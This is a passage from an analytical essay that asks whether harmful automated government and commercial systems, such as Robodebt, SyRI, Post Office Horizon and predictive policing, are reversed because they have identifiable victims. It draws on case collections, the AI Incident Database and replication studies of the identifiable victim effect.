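| Arkansas | Their hours of care before the change | Legal aid lawyers | About 2 years |
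| Robodebt | Old payslips, if they had kept them | #NotMyDebt, legal aid lawyers | Over 4 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Very little | A lawyer, two reporters, members of parliament | Up to 15 years |

Victims seem to get decisions reversed faster when they have a good comparison. The students had the best one and their case was the fastest, while the Dutch parents had the worst and theirs was the slowest. But Arkansas took longer than Michigan, even though the Arkansas victims understood their position sooner, and the students had other advantages. They were all harmed on the same day, with university places at stake that month. A replacement for every lowered grade was also already on file, so the government could reverse the decisions without finding any money. The Australian government had counted on the income from Robodebt, and giving it up also meant paying refunds.

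Unlike most of the others, the students had also not been accused of anything. In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, the harm was an accusation that the victim had cheated or at least been overpaid. The agencies therefore saw anyone who objected as a suspect denying the charge, as a guilty person would be expected to do. This reverses the order that Felstiner and colleagues describe, because the agency made its claim first, and the injured person had to defeat it before anyone would listen to theirs.

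Officials did not become more likely to believe victims as the number of victims grew. When many people deny fraud, it can look as if many people are committing it, especially to officials whose job is to find fraud. Robodebt gained hundreds of thousands of victims without becoming any harder to defend. Britain's Post Office Horizon case, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of people who ran local branches, followed a similar course. The disbelief gave way when something other than the victims' word became available. In Australia, the department faced the prospect of a judgment that it could not avoid by cancelling one more debt. In the Netherlands, a series of documents emerged, some from inside the tax authority, and there were politicians with the power to demand more. By then, many parents had been saying the same thing under their own names for over five years.

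## Whether identifiable victims are necessary or sufficient for reversal

The five cases described so far are famous, possibly because they had identifiable victims, so a better test of the first premise would use cases that researchers collected without regard to whether they had identifiable victims. Strictly, identifiable victims are *necessary* if nobody ever reverses a harmful system without them, and they are *sufficient* if having them always leads to reversal. The argument from victims does not need them to be sufficient, but optimists who cite Robodebt and expect the next bad scheme to be reversed too are assuming something close to that.

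### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) was the first large collection of automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled, and it predates chatbots such as ChatGPT. It covers Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, asked experts and campaign groups for examples and searched news reports and government documents. By September 2020 they had found 61 systems, just over half of them in policing and law.

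Of these, 31 ended after entering use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, although some of the affected police forces may already have tried it.

Redden and colleagues also recorded what had influenced each decision. Official doubts about whether the system worked played a part in 31 cases, criticism or protest by civil society groups in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. A system could have several factors, and the counts for all ten categories add up to 147, or about 2.4 per system. Nine of the 19 cases of legal action were city councils voting for a ban. The other ten were legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded.

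These counts fit badly with the strict reading, since the most common factor does not require a victim. Kent Police, the first British force to use the crime-prediction software PredPol, stopped using it after five years because it was hard to show that it had reduced crime and the force did not want to keep paying for a licence. Los Angeles County tested a child abuse prediction tool on old reports, found a false positive rate of 95% and dropped it without using it on any live cases.

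But a police force that cancels software because it isn't worth the money is protecting its own budget, not correcting an injury to anyone. In the gradual scenarios, the systems that do the damage work well for whoever runs them. A government that replaced most of its staff with cheap and competent AI would find nothing wrong when it reviewed the AI's effectiveness, even if citizens were slowly losing their influence over the government.

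Better counterexamples are cases in which other people were worse off. North Tyneside Council used software to decide which benefit claims needed closer checks. The council stopped using it in 2019 because the software often rated low-risk claims as high-risk, which delayed payments to what Redden and colleagues call "an unknown number of people". As far as the public record shows, those claimants were statistical victims. Denmark shut down a tax collection system called EFI in 2015 after an official review found it too flawed to fix. Expired and uncollected claims had cost the public billions of kroner, a loss spread across all taxpayers.

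The bans on facial recognition also fit poorly with the strict reading. San Francisco passed the first one in May 2019, about a year before the public heard of any American whom police had wrongly arrested because of a false match. Campaigners relied largely on error rates, especially Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that commercial systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women. But they sometimes named individuals too. In August 2019 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of California's state legislators through a facial recognition system, which wrongly matched 26 of them with mugshots. One of the 26, Phil Ting, sponsored a law that kept the technology off police body cameras for three years.

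However, a city that has never relied on facial recognition gives up very little by banning it, and banning an unused system prevents harm without reversing anything. The 31 systems that ended after use are more relevant to the argument. Critical media coverage featured in 17 of those cases, and none is on record for the other 14.

This evidence does not settle the weak reading. The collection contains only cancelled systems, so it gives no reversal rate, and Redden and colleagues did not code whether the victims were identifiable. Even if they had, the presence of an identifiable victim would not show that the victim contributed to the cancellation. Sweden used an automated system to warn unemployed people who missed their obligations and to withhold their payments. Each wrong decision had a named recipient, but the government switched the system off in 2018 after a review found 10–15% of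 its decisions were wrong, and the protests reporters mentioned came from caseworkers.

### Forty campaigns and their six phases

Failed campaigns help show whether identifiable victims are sufficient for reversal. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) compared 40 campaigns against algorithms. In 24 of them the owner had abandoned the algorithm by the time of writing, and in 16 it was still in use. That 60% share doesn't measure how often such campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose cases for variety and good documentation, and stopped adding them when they learned nothing more about the process from new ones. They also counted an algorithm as abandoned if at least one of its users had given it up, so PredPol counts as a success although dozens of American cities still had contracts with the company.

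Johnson and colleagues divide the process into six phases, which can repeat, overlap or drop out:

- **Discovery:** people learn that a system exists, or that it does harm.
- **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and home care nurses estimated what a proposed algorithm would do to the care of 1,200 patients.
- **Dissemination:** critics take the evidence to a wider public.
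- **Dialogue:** the owner answers, often with a denial that it later withdraws.
- **Decision:** the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to keep, repair or abandon the system.
- **Death:** the system winds down, and its owner may or may not undo past decisions and compensate people.

Naming, blaming and claiming, as Felstiner and colleagues describe it, begins with somebody who has been injured. In this sequence, discovery can begin with a document about a system that is not known to have injured anyone in particular. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Students at Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers had built the system, then used a public records request to show that nobody had properly consulted the neighbourhoods concerned. The mayor stopped the programme over fears of racial bias, and no wrongly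 policed resident had to come forward.

Widespread attention online made a prompt answer much more likely. Zoom users complained that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin, but the company did not respond until one complaint went viral. Owners who dealt with critics in private were less likely to fix the problem or withdraw the system. The Australian government's habit of cancelling one debt at a time is an extreme example.

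The few in-person protests all concerned a system meant for a particular place, while criticism of algorithms with scattered users stayed online. In Brooklyn, tenants demonstrated outside their building against their landlord's plan to install facial recognition at the entrance. The landlord had not yet scanned anybody, but the tenants knew the cameras would scan their faces. So people can identify themselves as victims before any harm occurs, provided they know who will be harmed.

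Owners chose most of the 24 abandonments themselves, although usually under pressure. Every abandonment that came about through the courts or official enforcement took much longer than the voluntary ones, often several years. The lawyers who challenged Idaho's cuts to home care spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts.

Johnson and colleagues also found that algorithms in consumer products were abandoned sooner than those that organisations used on other people. Identifiability does not explain the difference, since a welfare office has every claimant's name and a company may have every customer's. Customers are more likely to know that they are dealing with an algorithm, and that knowledge seems to matter more here than being named in the system's records.

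Failed campaigns show that identifiable victims are not sufficient for reversal. Spain's VioGén system estimates the danger that a violent partner poses to a woman who has gone to the police. It underestimated the danger in some cases, so women went without protection they needed. Few harms seem more concentrated, but Spain has kept and updated the system. Jordan's Takaful programme, which uses an algorithm to decide which poor families get cash, also survived a campaign. Its officials would not release the poverty indicators the algorithm used, so a family that got nothing could not check the decision.

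Some of the recorded reversals are also less complete than they look. A month after the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Another police technology company later bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and still maintains versions of the software.

### Victims without a known culprit

The more recent *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed incidents rather than cancellations, using the 962 that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. The database's editors tag news reports that contain a response to an incident, and 48 of the incidents had at least one such report. The paper found no sign that a response was more likely when everybody knew who was responsible. The same organisation had both built and run the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents with no known developer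 or deployer were 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response.

About 14 of the 90 incidents without a known culprit (15%) had a response, compared with about 34 of the other 870 (4%).

However, the editors set out to record official acknowledgements from developers and deployers, and only five of the 163 tagged reports fit that description. When nobody knew who was responsible, the reports described what victims, parents, police and politicians did. The gap therefore measures public reaction, and is weak evidence about accountability and no evidence about reversal. Timing may also explain part of the gap, because tagging began in 2023 and 80% of the incidents without a known culprit involve deepfakes, many of them recent.

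One of those incidents happened at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude pictures of female students circulated in 2023. The police had trouble investigating because they could not recover any of the images. One of the girls, who was 14, and her mother campaigned for new laws and met legislators in Washington. The harm was severe and the victims were identifiable, but nobody could trace the harm to a particular system. This suggests that victims can bring about political action even without such a link, which mildly supports the weak reading. However, the proposed laws targeted people who make or share such images, and no company had to withdraw anything.

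The database also has many cases that had a victim and a culprit but led to very little change. It includes 41 incidents in which users of Tesla's cars crashed, some fatally. After three false arrests in Detroit, people named the victims, traced the harm to facial recognition and proved it in a successful lawsuit. The police tightened their rules on the technology but kept using it and defended its benefits.

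Who the victim is may also matter. Microsoft published a blog post about what it would learn after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages to the public in 2016, but it opened an investigation within a month when a later product harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call their evidence on this point tentative, and a single pair of incidents is weak evidence, though the difference is what Olson's theory would predict.

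### SyRI

The Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI is a good test of the strict reading because a court stopped it in a case brought mainly by organisations. SyRI linked government files on matters such as work, tax, housing and benefits, and produced "risk reports" naming people or businesses that seemed worth investigating. Most earlier projects using SyRI or its forerunners targeted particular neighbourhoods.

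According to the Hague District Court (2020), officials kept a register of these reports but did not separately tell the people in it, who had to ask. A family under investigation would therefore have had no particular reason to think of SyRI. The state could name everyone the system had flagged, but those people could not easily have found out that they were flagged. This is the knowledge gap Smuha describes, which the law helped create in this case.

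Five organisations sued the state in March 2018: a human rights group, two privacy and civil rights groups, an association of psychotherapy practices and a council representing people who use the benefits system. A trade union federation joined them. Two individuals were also claimants. The court describes one as a philosopher, lawyer, author and columnist, and the other as an author, columnist and presenter. Neither description mentions a risk report. Their role as well-known supporters of a cause differed from that of a nurse with a false debt.

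The Hague District Court ruled in February 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Its public summary of the ruling, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, describes the use of SyRI as "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using the system in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, and that the government did not appeal.

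Johnson and colleagues describe the ruling differently, saying the court stopped an algorithm that had falsely predicted benefits fraud by thousands of low-income residents. The court's summary contains no such finding, and their description seems to fit the childcare benefits affair better. The mistake matters when counting cases because it attributes identifiable victims to a reversal that did not depend on them.

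SyRI is enough to refute the strict reading, that reversal requires identifiable victims, but it gives limited reason to expect reversal when harms are gradual. Dutch law, unlike many legal systems, lets organisations sue on behalf of interests that they exist to protect. The claimants could also rely on an established right to privacy, held by every person in the linked files, so the court could recognise the harm even though it was diffuse and most of the people affected did not know about it. There is no equally well-established right that covers a gradual harm such as the loss of citizens' ability to tell what is true.

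### Reversals before or without a complaint

The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe developed a model that combined information about families to find vulnerable children before they showed any signs of trouble. Early in 2018, three local authorities asked for an exemption from data protection rules so they could use it. The national government planned to let all 98 municipalities do the same. Academics, politicians and the public objected, and the government shelved the plan that December.

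The model's general use was still only a proposal, so no parent could say that it had wrongly flagged their child. News of a data leak at a municipality seems to have been the deciding factor. According to Redden and colleagues, a spokeswoman for one of the governing parties said afterwards that municipalities were not equipped to protect so much personal data. The people in the leaked files were identifiable victims of poor security, and the leak helped stop a different system that had not harmed them.

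Oregon dropped its child welfare algorithm in 2022, after an Associated Press story about a similar tool in Pennsylvania that had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation. According to Johnson and colleagues, the decision came two weeks after the story and followed four years of work on the algorithm. A US senator had also asked the state's child welfare department about racial bias. The victims in the story were mostly statistical rather than identifiable, and they lived in another state.

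Amsterdam abandoned a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate because of problems the city itself had measured. It had tried hard to make the model fair. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw*, early tests showed a bias against people with a migration background, which the developers corrected by reweighting the training data. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model was biased in other directions, including against women and Dutch nationals, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Some applicants may have been investigated needlessly, but the city ended the project without waiting for a scandal or for any of them to discover this and complain.

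Amsterdam's officials, however, knew what had happened to the childcare parents, so they had strong reason to measure bias and to take a bad result seriously. In that sense the reversal did have identifiable victims, but an earlier system had harmed them. Oregon and Gladsaxe can be read the same way. Knowledge of one system's victims can protect people from the next system. This helps welfare claimants, but it helps much less with a kind of harm that has never had identifiable victims.

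Zillow Offers is a commercial case. The American property website Zillow used an algorithm to help set the prices it paid for houses, which it planned to resell at a profit. In 2021 it found that it had paid too much for thousands of them, which benefited the homeowners who sold to it. Zillow wrote down the houses' value by about $304 million in a single quarter, closed the business and announced that it would lay off 25% of its staff.

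Zillow was itself the victim in this case, although people sometimes cite it as a reversal without one. Its accounts recorded a large loss, which it could trace to its own forecasts. Because it also owned the system, it did not have to persuade an agency, find a lawyer or wait for a reporter. Kent's licence fees and Denmark's uncollected taxes are milder examples of a loss reaching someone with the power to switch the system off.

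That suggests revising the first premise. Reversal seems to depend less on whether victims are identifiable than on whether the harm, or a credible threat of it, reaches someone who can stop the system or force others to stop it. Identifiable victims are one way for this to happen, and losses to the owner are another. The revised premise fits SyRI and Zillow better, but it gives no more reason for optimism about gradual harms, because the owners of systems that cause such harms would mostly benefit from them.

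### What evidence would show necessity

A proper test would sort harmful systems into four groups:

| | Reversed | Not reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | *a* | *b* |
| No identifiable victims | *c* | *d* |

Identifiable victims are neither necessary nor sufficient for reversal, since SyRI and North Tyneside's system were reversed without them, while VioGén and Detroit's system had them and were not reversed. A weaker claim is that systems with identifiable victims are reversed at a higher rate than systems without them. Redden and colleagues collected only cases of reversal. Johnson and colleagues also included systems that were not reversed, but only where somebody had campaigned, and Pi and Lee's newer collection has the same limitation. Every collection has very few systems that had no identifiable victims and were not reversed, the group where unnoticed gradual harms would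 also be found.

Researchers could make progress without counting every harmful system. They could borrow a method from epidemiologists, who often study a rare disease by comparing how many people with and without it, in a sample of each, had been exposed to the suspected cause. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 45 of 60 reversed systems had identifiable victims, and so did 30 of 60 harmful systems that survived. The odds ratio is then (45 × 30)/(30 × 15) = 3. The odds of reversal would be three times as high for harmful systems with identifiable victims as for those without, whether most harmful systems survive or hardly any do.

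Missing cases need not distort this ratio. If researchers overlook half of the victimless systems in both columns, *c* and *d* shrink by the same proportion and the ratio stays the same. But a cancellation can draw attention to an obscure system. If the researchers found all the victimless systems that were reversed but only half of those that survived, the true value of *d* would be 60 and the true ratio would be 6, so the measured ratio would understate how much victims matter.

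Researchers would have to find the surviving systems somewhere other than news reports, and could draw a random sample from the registers that Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York publish of the algorithms they use. Auditors would then judge how much harm each system did, without knowing whether anyone had complained or whether the city had later withdrawn it. Researchers should compare systems that do similar amounts of harm and would be about as hard for their owners to give up. Otherwise identifiable victims might appear to cause reversals that happened because the harm was worse or the system was easier to replace.

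Researchers could also compare like with like by looking at products with many buyers. Los Angeles, Santa Cruz and Kent gave up predictive policing software while dozens of other places kept theirs, and several British councils dropped the kind of benefit-checking software that North Tyneside used while others kept using it. A researcher could check whether the places that gave up a product were also those where somebody could identify a person it had harmed. Active campaigners would complicate the comparison, because they both find victims and press for cancellation. Cases like Zillow's would need their own category, because counting them as victimless would make diffuse harm look easier to correct than it is, and counting them with the welfare cases would exaggerate how much ordinary victims can achieve.

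## Why named victims and sudden events draw attention

The usual explanation for why named victims draw attention is that people care more about a person than about a number. The classic illustration comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), an essay on how much a society should pay to reduce the risk of death. Schelling wrote that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that would keep her alive until Christmas, strangers will send a flood of small donations. But few people will grieve or donate on reading that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate and slightly more patients will die.

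If this applies to automated systems, identifiable victims would lead to reversals because the public and officials feel for them. Psychologists have tested the underlying claim for decades, and the evidence for it has weakened.

### Sympathy for one person

Schelling's girl differs from the hospital patients in more ways than being identified. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, considered four other differences. The details about her are vivid, she is certain to die without help, and people decide whether to help her after the misfortune has struck. She is also the whole group at risk, so helping her saves 100% of it. Their two studies mainly supported this last explanation. It implies that a harm could cause alarm without named victims if it struck a large part of a small group. Ten deaths would then cause more alarm in a village of 200 than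 in a country of many millions.

Later experiments kept the size of the group constant. In one, a charity asked for money to house a needy family. It told some people that it had already selected the family and others that it would do so later. People gave more when the charity had already chosen, even though nobody learned which family it was.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Half the letters had a photograph and short description of a little girl, and the other half had statistics about starvation in Africa. Half the participants in each group first read a short lesson on how people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Its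 example was "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a Texas well in 1987 and received more than $700,000 from the public.

| Average donation | Letter about the girl | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

Without the lesson, the appeal about the girl raised well over twice as much as the appeal based on statistics. The lesson led people to give similar amounts to both, but only because they gave less to the girl.

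Each average comes from only about 30 people, and the evidence that sympathy caused the difference in donations is weak. Participants' ratings of how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt did not differ significantly between the groups. The only sign that feelings may have mattered is that these ratings correlated more strongly with donations among people who read about the girl without the lesson (.55, against .33 to .39 in the other groups).

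### What the replications found

*The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) pooled 41 studies and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly with a single victim, or in studies with features such as a request for money or a photograph of a poor child who was hardly to blame. Few victims of automated systems fit that description. Robodebt's victims were mostly adults, and the government had told them all that they owed it money.

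In 2023 the psychologists Maier, Wong and Feldman published a preregistered replication of two of the experiments by Small and colleagues, and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists their estimate of the variation explained as zero, with an upper limit of 0.3%. However, their participants only said what they would give, while the original participants gave away real money.

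The same team reanalysed Lee and Feeley's collection to correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. The average correlation fell from .05 to .002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. In a signed peer review of another team's study, Feldman describes starting out hoping to find a solid phenomenon and changing views because of the evidence. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* disputes the correction, arguing that the method averages over several statistical models, one of which assumes an effect of exactly zero, and so pulls estimates towards zero even when a real effect exists.

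Newer experiments do not depend on that correction. In *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023) let people choose, with real money, between keeping 60 pence while a child in need got 10 and an equal split of 50 pence each. In the second of two experiments, some participants learned the child's name, age, gender and nationality and saw a photograph. Of these, 91% chose the equal split, compared with 93% of those who knew nothing about the child. Vu and colleagues warn that almost everyone was already generous, which left little room for these details to increase giving.

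That caution applies less to another part of the same experiment, in which participants had to click a button to find out how their choice would affect the child. Clicking was free, but more than half did not do it. Among participants whose own interest conflicted with the child's, 64% of those who had seen the photograph made the generous choice, compared with 66% of those who had not. The photograph made no visible difference, even though there was plenty of room for improvement.

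*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants, whose donations were again hypothetical. Identifying a child made people feel more but did not increase their pledges. In one study, a letter that parents had written to a child who died of cancer drew smaller pledges than a plain description of the hospital's work. Pledges were higher when people first said what they would give to one child and then what they would give to all 20 children in a kindergarten. These people offered the group about $90 on average, compared with $47 from people asked only about the group.

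Support for a policy is more relevant to reversals than donations are. *The elusive power of the individual victim* measured both, along with volunteering, and found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Individual stories can also backfire. In experiments for *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that people who watched television reports about particular poor people tended to blame the poor for their poverty more than people who watched reports about poverty in general did. A newspaper profile of one person with a welfare debt could similarly make readers wonder what that person did wrong.

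The most recent review, by René Bekkers and colleagues in Amsterdam, is also unfavourable. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that they found the effect had failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. They did find support for asking people for money in person.

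Sympathy for one person is therefore a very weak explanation for why named victims matter. The effect could be stronger outside the laboratory, where people see months of news coverage rather than a photograph and a paragraph, but that shouldn't be assumed.

This weakens the first premise much less than it might appear to, because identifiable victims have advantages that don't depend on anyone's feelings. They can sue and testify, they may have lost enough to make complaining worthwhile, and a lawyer who has met one victim knows what to look for in the next. Deanna Amato, for example, had a legal claim over Robodebt whether or not the judge felt sorry for her.

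If identifiable victims matter because they can sue, rather than because they attract sympathy, gradual harms are harder to address. A campaign could attract sympathy with one appealing example, but that example would not give anyone the right to sue over damage to public knowledge.

### Competition for the news

Reporters also find some harms easier to cover than others. Critical press coverage preceded many of the cancellations that Redden and colleagues collected, but it may not have caused them, since a worse system attracts more reporters and gives its owner more reason to drop it. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) avoids this problem in its study of 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The main American television networks covered about 10% of these disasters in their evening news, and the US Office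 of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19%.

For example, a storm in India killed 250 people when there was little other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released American aid. About a year later, in May 1999, another storm in India killed 278 people on the day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and its victims got no relief from the US government.

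Eisensee and Strömberg looked for the same pattern across all the disasters, using two measures of competing news. The first was whether the Olympic Games were on in the days after a disaster. The second, which they call news pressure, was the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast spent on its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, the top three stories took up 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme.

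The Olympics do not make an earthquake more or less deadly. If comparable disasters get less relief during the Games, and the Games affect relief only by crowding disasters out of the news, then the difference reveals the effect of coverage. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the networks cover 12% of disasters at ordinary times and 7% during the Games, while the share receiving relief falls from 20% to 17%. The effect of coverage is the fall in relief divided by the fall in coverage:

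(20% − 17%)/(12% − 7%) = 0.6

Coverage would then raise the chance of relief by 60 percentage points, but only for disasters that make the news on a quiet day and not on a busy one. The networks would report an enormous earthquake however busy the news day, so the method cannot be used to measure how much coverage matters for disasters of that size. The actual estimates also adjusted for the numbers killed and affected, the country, the season and the year, and Eisensee and Strömberg describe the effect as large.

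The calculation would be misleading if major events also distracted the officials who decide on relief. That could easily happen during a war or a political crisis but is less likely during the Olympics, which is a good reason to use them as a separate test.

The networks were far more likely to cover some kinds of disaster than others. For each person killed by a volcano, a drought had to kill 40,000 to have the same chance of coverage. A volcano erupts suddenly and looks spectacular, while a drought worsens gradually. A disaster in Africa also had to kill 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe to have the same chance of coverage.

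Droughts were nevertheless among the disasters most likely to receive American relief. They were very severe on average, and an ambassador could declare a disaster without television coverage. Weak coverage put slow disasters at a disadvantage, but the office responsible for disaster relief still responded to many of them.

A government may prefer to keep quiet about a slow disaster such as a drought. Grossman (2024), in *No relief*, argues that leaders who ask for foreign aid in such a disaster look incompetent to powerful donor countries, because the request reveals the state's failure. An agency that has run a faulty automated system for years has a similar reason to keep quiet, which gets stronger the longer the system runs.

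### Famine and chronic hunger

The contrast between sudden and slow harm is best known from research on hunger. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen point out that India had no major famine after independence in 1947, whereas the Bengal famine of 1943 had killed about three million people. China, which had no free press or political opposition, suffered a famine from 1958 to 1961 that killed up to 30 million.

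In ordinary years, however, India did worse than China. In the mid-1980s, about 12 of every 1,000 Indians died each year, compared with 7 of every 1,000 Chinese. Drèze and Sen multiplied the difference by India's population of 781 million:

(0.012 − 0.007) × 781 million ≈ 3.9 million extra deaths a year

At that rate, more people died in India every eight years from its higher ordinary death rate than died in the whole Chinese famine. Drèze and Sen argue that newspapers report a famine and the opposition uses it to embarrass the government, so the government acts early. Persistent undernourishment and disease seldom make headlines or cause a government to lose an election.

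A chronically hungry child is an identifiable victim. Any clinic can weigh the child and record a name, and the harm is severe. If Drèze and Sen are right, suddenness affects attention separately from identifiability, so harms that are slow and have no identifiable victims are less likely to draw attention for two reasons.

Critics reply that elections and newspapers do not reliably prevent famine. In *Famine Crimes* (1997), Alex de Waal, who studies famine in Africa, discusses Sudan, where huge numbers of people in the south starved in 1988 under an elected government. Newspapers in the capital were fairly free, but the victims were on the other side of a civil war and the government faced few political consequences for letting them die. De Waal concludes that famine ends where people have won protection from it as a political right, and that publicity alone will not secure that right. Drèze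 and Sen give weight to political pressure as well as information, so the disagreement is partly about how reliably democracies produce that pressure.

The comparison between famine and chronic hunger has another weakness as evidence about attention, since democracies may neglect chronic hunger partly because it is harder to fix. A government can often stop a famine with a few months of grain and paid public work, whereas ending chronic hunger takes decades of spending on health, clean water and incomes.

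### A lake that stops freezing

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues presented the same warming in two ways, changing only how sudden it looked. Some participants saw a graph of a town's winter temperatures over several decades, and others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. All of them rated how much climate change had affected the town.

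Across experiments with 799 participants, people who saw the lake record gave ratings 0.40 standard deviations higher, on average, than people who saw the temperatures. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time (50% would mean no difference). Further experiments and computer modelling suggested that this happened because people perceived a sudden break between the old climate and the new one when the frozen winters became rare, although the underlying change was gradual.

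People can take a slow change more seriously even without a victim, as they did in these experiments, if it crosses a threshold that matters to them. This is mild evidence against the idea that gradual harms are bound to go unnoticed, although people who rate a problem as serious may still do nothing about it. Presenting a change this way also depends on someone having kept the right record for decades. A researcher could draw a chart like the lake one for newspaper closures, because a town either has a local newspaper or does not. They could not draw one for residents' ability to tell true reports from false ones, because no town keeps a yes-or-no record of it.

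### Less outrage at a machine

People can notice a harm without being angry about it, and their anger depends partly on who or what caused it. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues compared reactions to sex discrimination in hiring by a person and by an algorithm. In eight studies, whose participants included tech workers and members of the public, people were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated and less inclined to hold the company legally liable.

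The main reason was that people were less likely to think an algorithm had acted from prejudice. A manager who rejects women may dislike them, but software that rejects women looks more like a faulty machine, even though the women lose the same jobs. Among the steps from injury to complaint, the algorithm weakens blaming even when naming has succeeded.

Small and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people were angrier at wrongdoers who had been identified than at those who had not. With an automated system, the person responsible may be one of several officials who approved its purchase years ago. Politicians can take advantage of this by blaming the system instead of the people who commissioned it. In August 2020, Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their exam results.

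The students protested against the algorithm anyway, and they won. The experiments measured reactions to a description of somebody else's bad luck, whereas victims have a more direct reason to be angry. Weaker outrage is likely to matter most when a campaign needs support from people the system has not harmed.

### Post Office Horizon

The British Post Office scandal is the strongest evidence that identifying the victims may not be enough to get an automated system reversed. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls at local branches where no money was missing. The Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. From 1999 to 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon.

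Victims were publicly identified long before the government cleared them. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, and Alan Bates, who had lost his branch, started a campaign group that year. Members of Parliament took up the cause and the BBC investigated. In December 2019, in a case brought by Bates and 554 others, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal cleared 39 people on a single day in April 2021, and a public inquiry heard from victims the following year. But most of those convicted still had to appeal individually, and many did not want to face another court. By the end of 2023, judges had overturned only about a tenth of the convictions.

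The broadcaster ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama, on consecutive evenings from 1 January 2024. On 10 January the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a law to clear the convicted sub-postmasters as a group. The law took effect on 24 May and quashed the convictions it covered in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without anyone having to appeal. Scotland passed its own law soon afterwards.

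Reporters and a judge had already identified the victims and established that the software was faulty, but the drama brought the story to millions of people in the same week. A reader of *Computer Weekly* in 2009 had little reason to think that the neighbours were angry too, whereas in January 2024 everyone could see that they were, including politicians who expected an election that year. The timing probably helped, because the first days of January are usually quiet, and Eisensee and Strömberg's results suggest that a story has more effect when there is little other news.

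It also gave the public a person to blame. Viewers who might have ignored a software bug watched executives and investigators insist that the software was sound. More than a million people signed a petition to strip Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, of an honour she had received in 2019, and she announced on 9 January that she would return it. This fits the findings of Bigman and colleagues, since the public directed much more anger at the people who had defended Horizon than at Horizon itself.

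Viewers also saw the sub-postmasters' stories together. The Post Office had told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. Someone who hears only one of their stories may suspect theft, but dozens of similar stories are harder to explain that way.

Sympathy must also have played some part. Watching well-acted characters for several hours is a much stronger stimulus than seeing a photograph in a donation experiment, so the failed replications do not rule out an effect here. The broadcast combined sympathy with the size of its audience, its timing and the presence of a culprit, so their separate effects cannot be determined from this case alone.

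The drama also came at a point when the government could act quickly. Because of the 2019 ruling, ministers did not have to decide whether to trust the sub-postmasters or the software, as they would have if the series had aired ten years earlier. In December 2023 the government's advisory board on Horizon compensation had recommended overturning all the convictions. Ministers might eventually have followed that advice without the drama, but in the four years after the ruling they had mostly left the victims to clear their names one at a time.

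## Whether gradual AI harms to knowledge and institutions have victims

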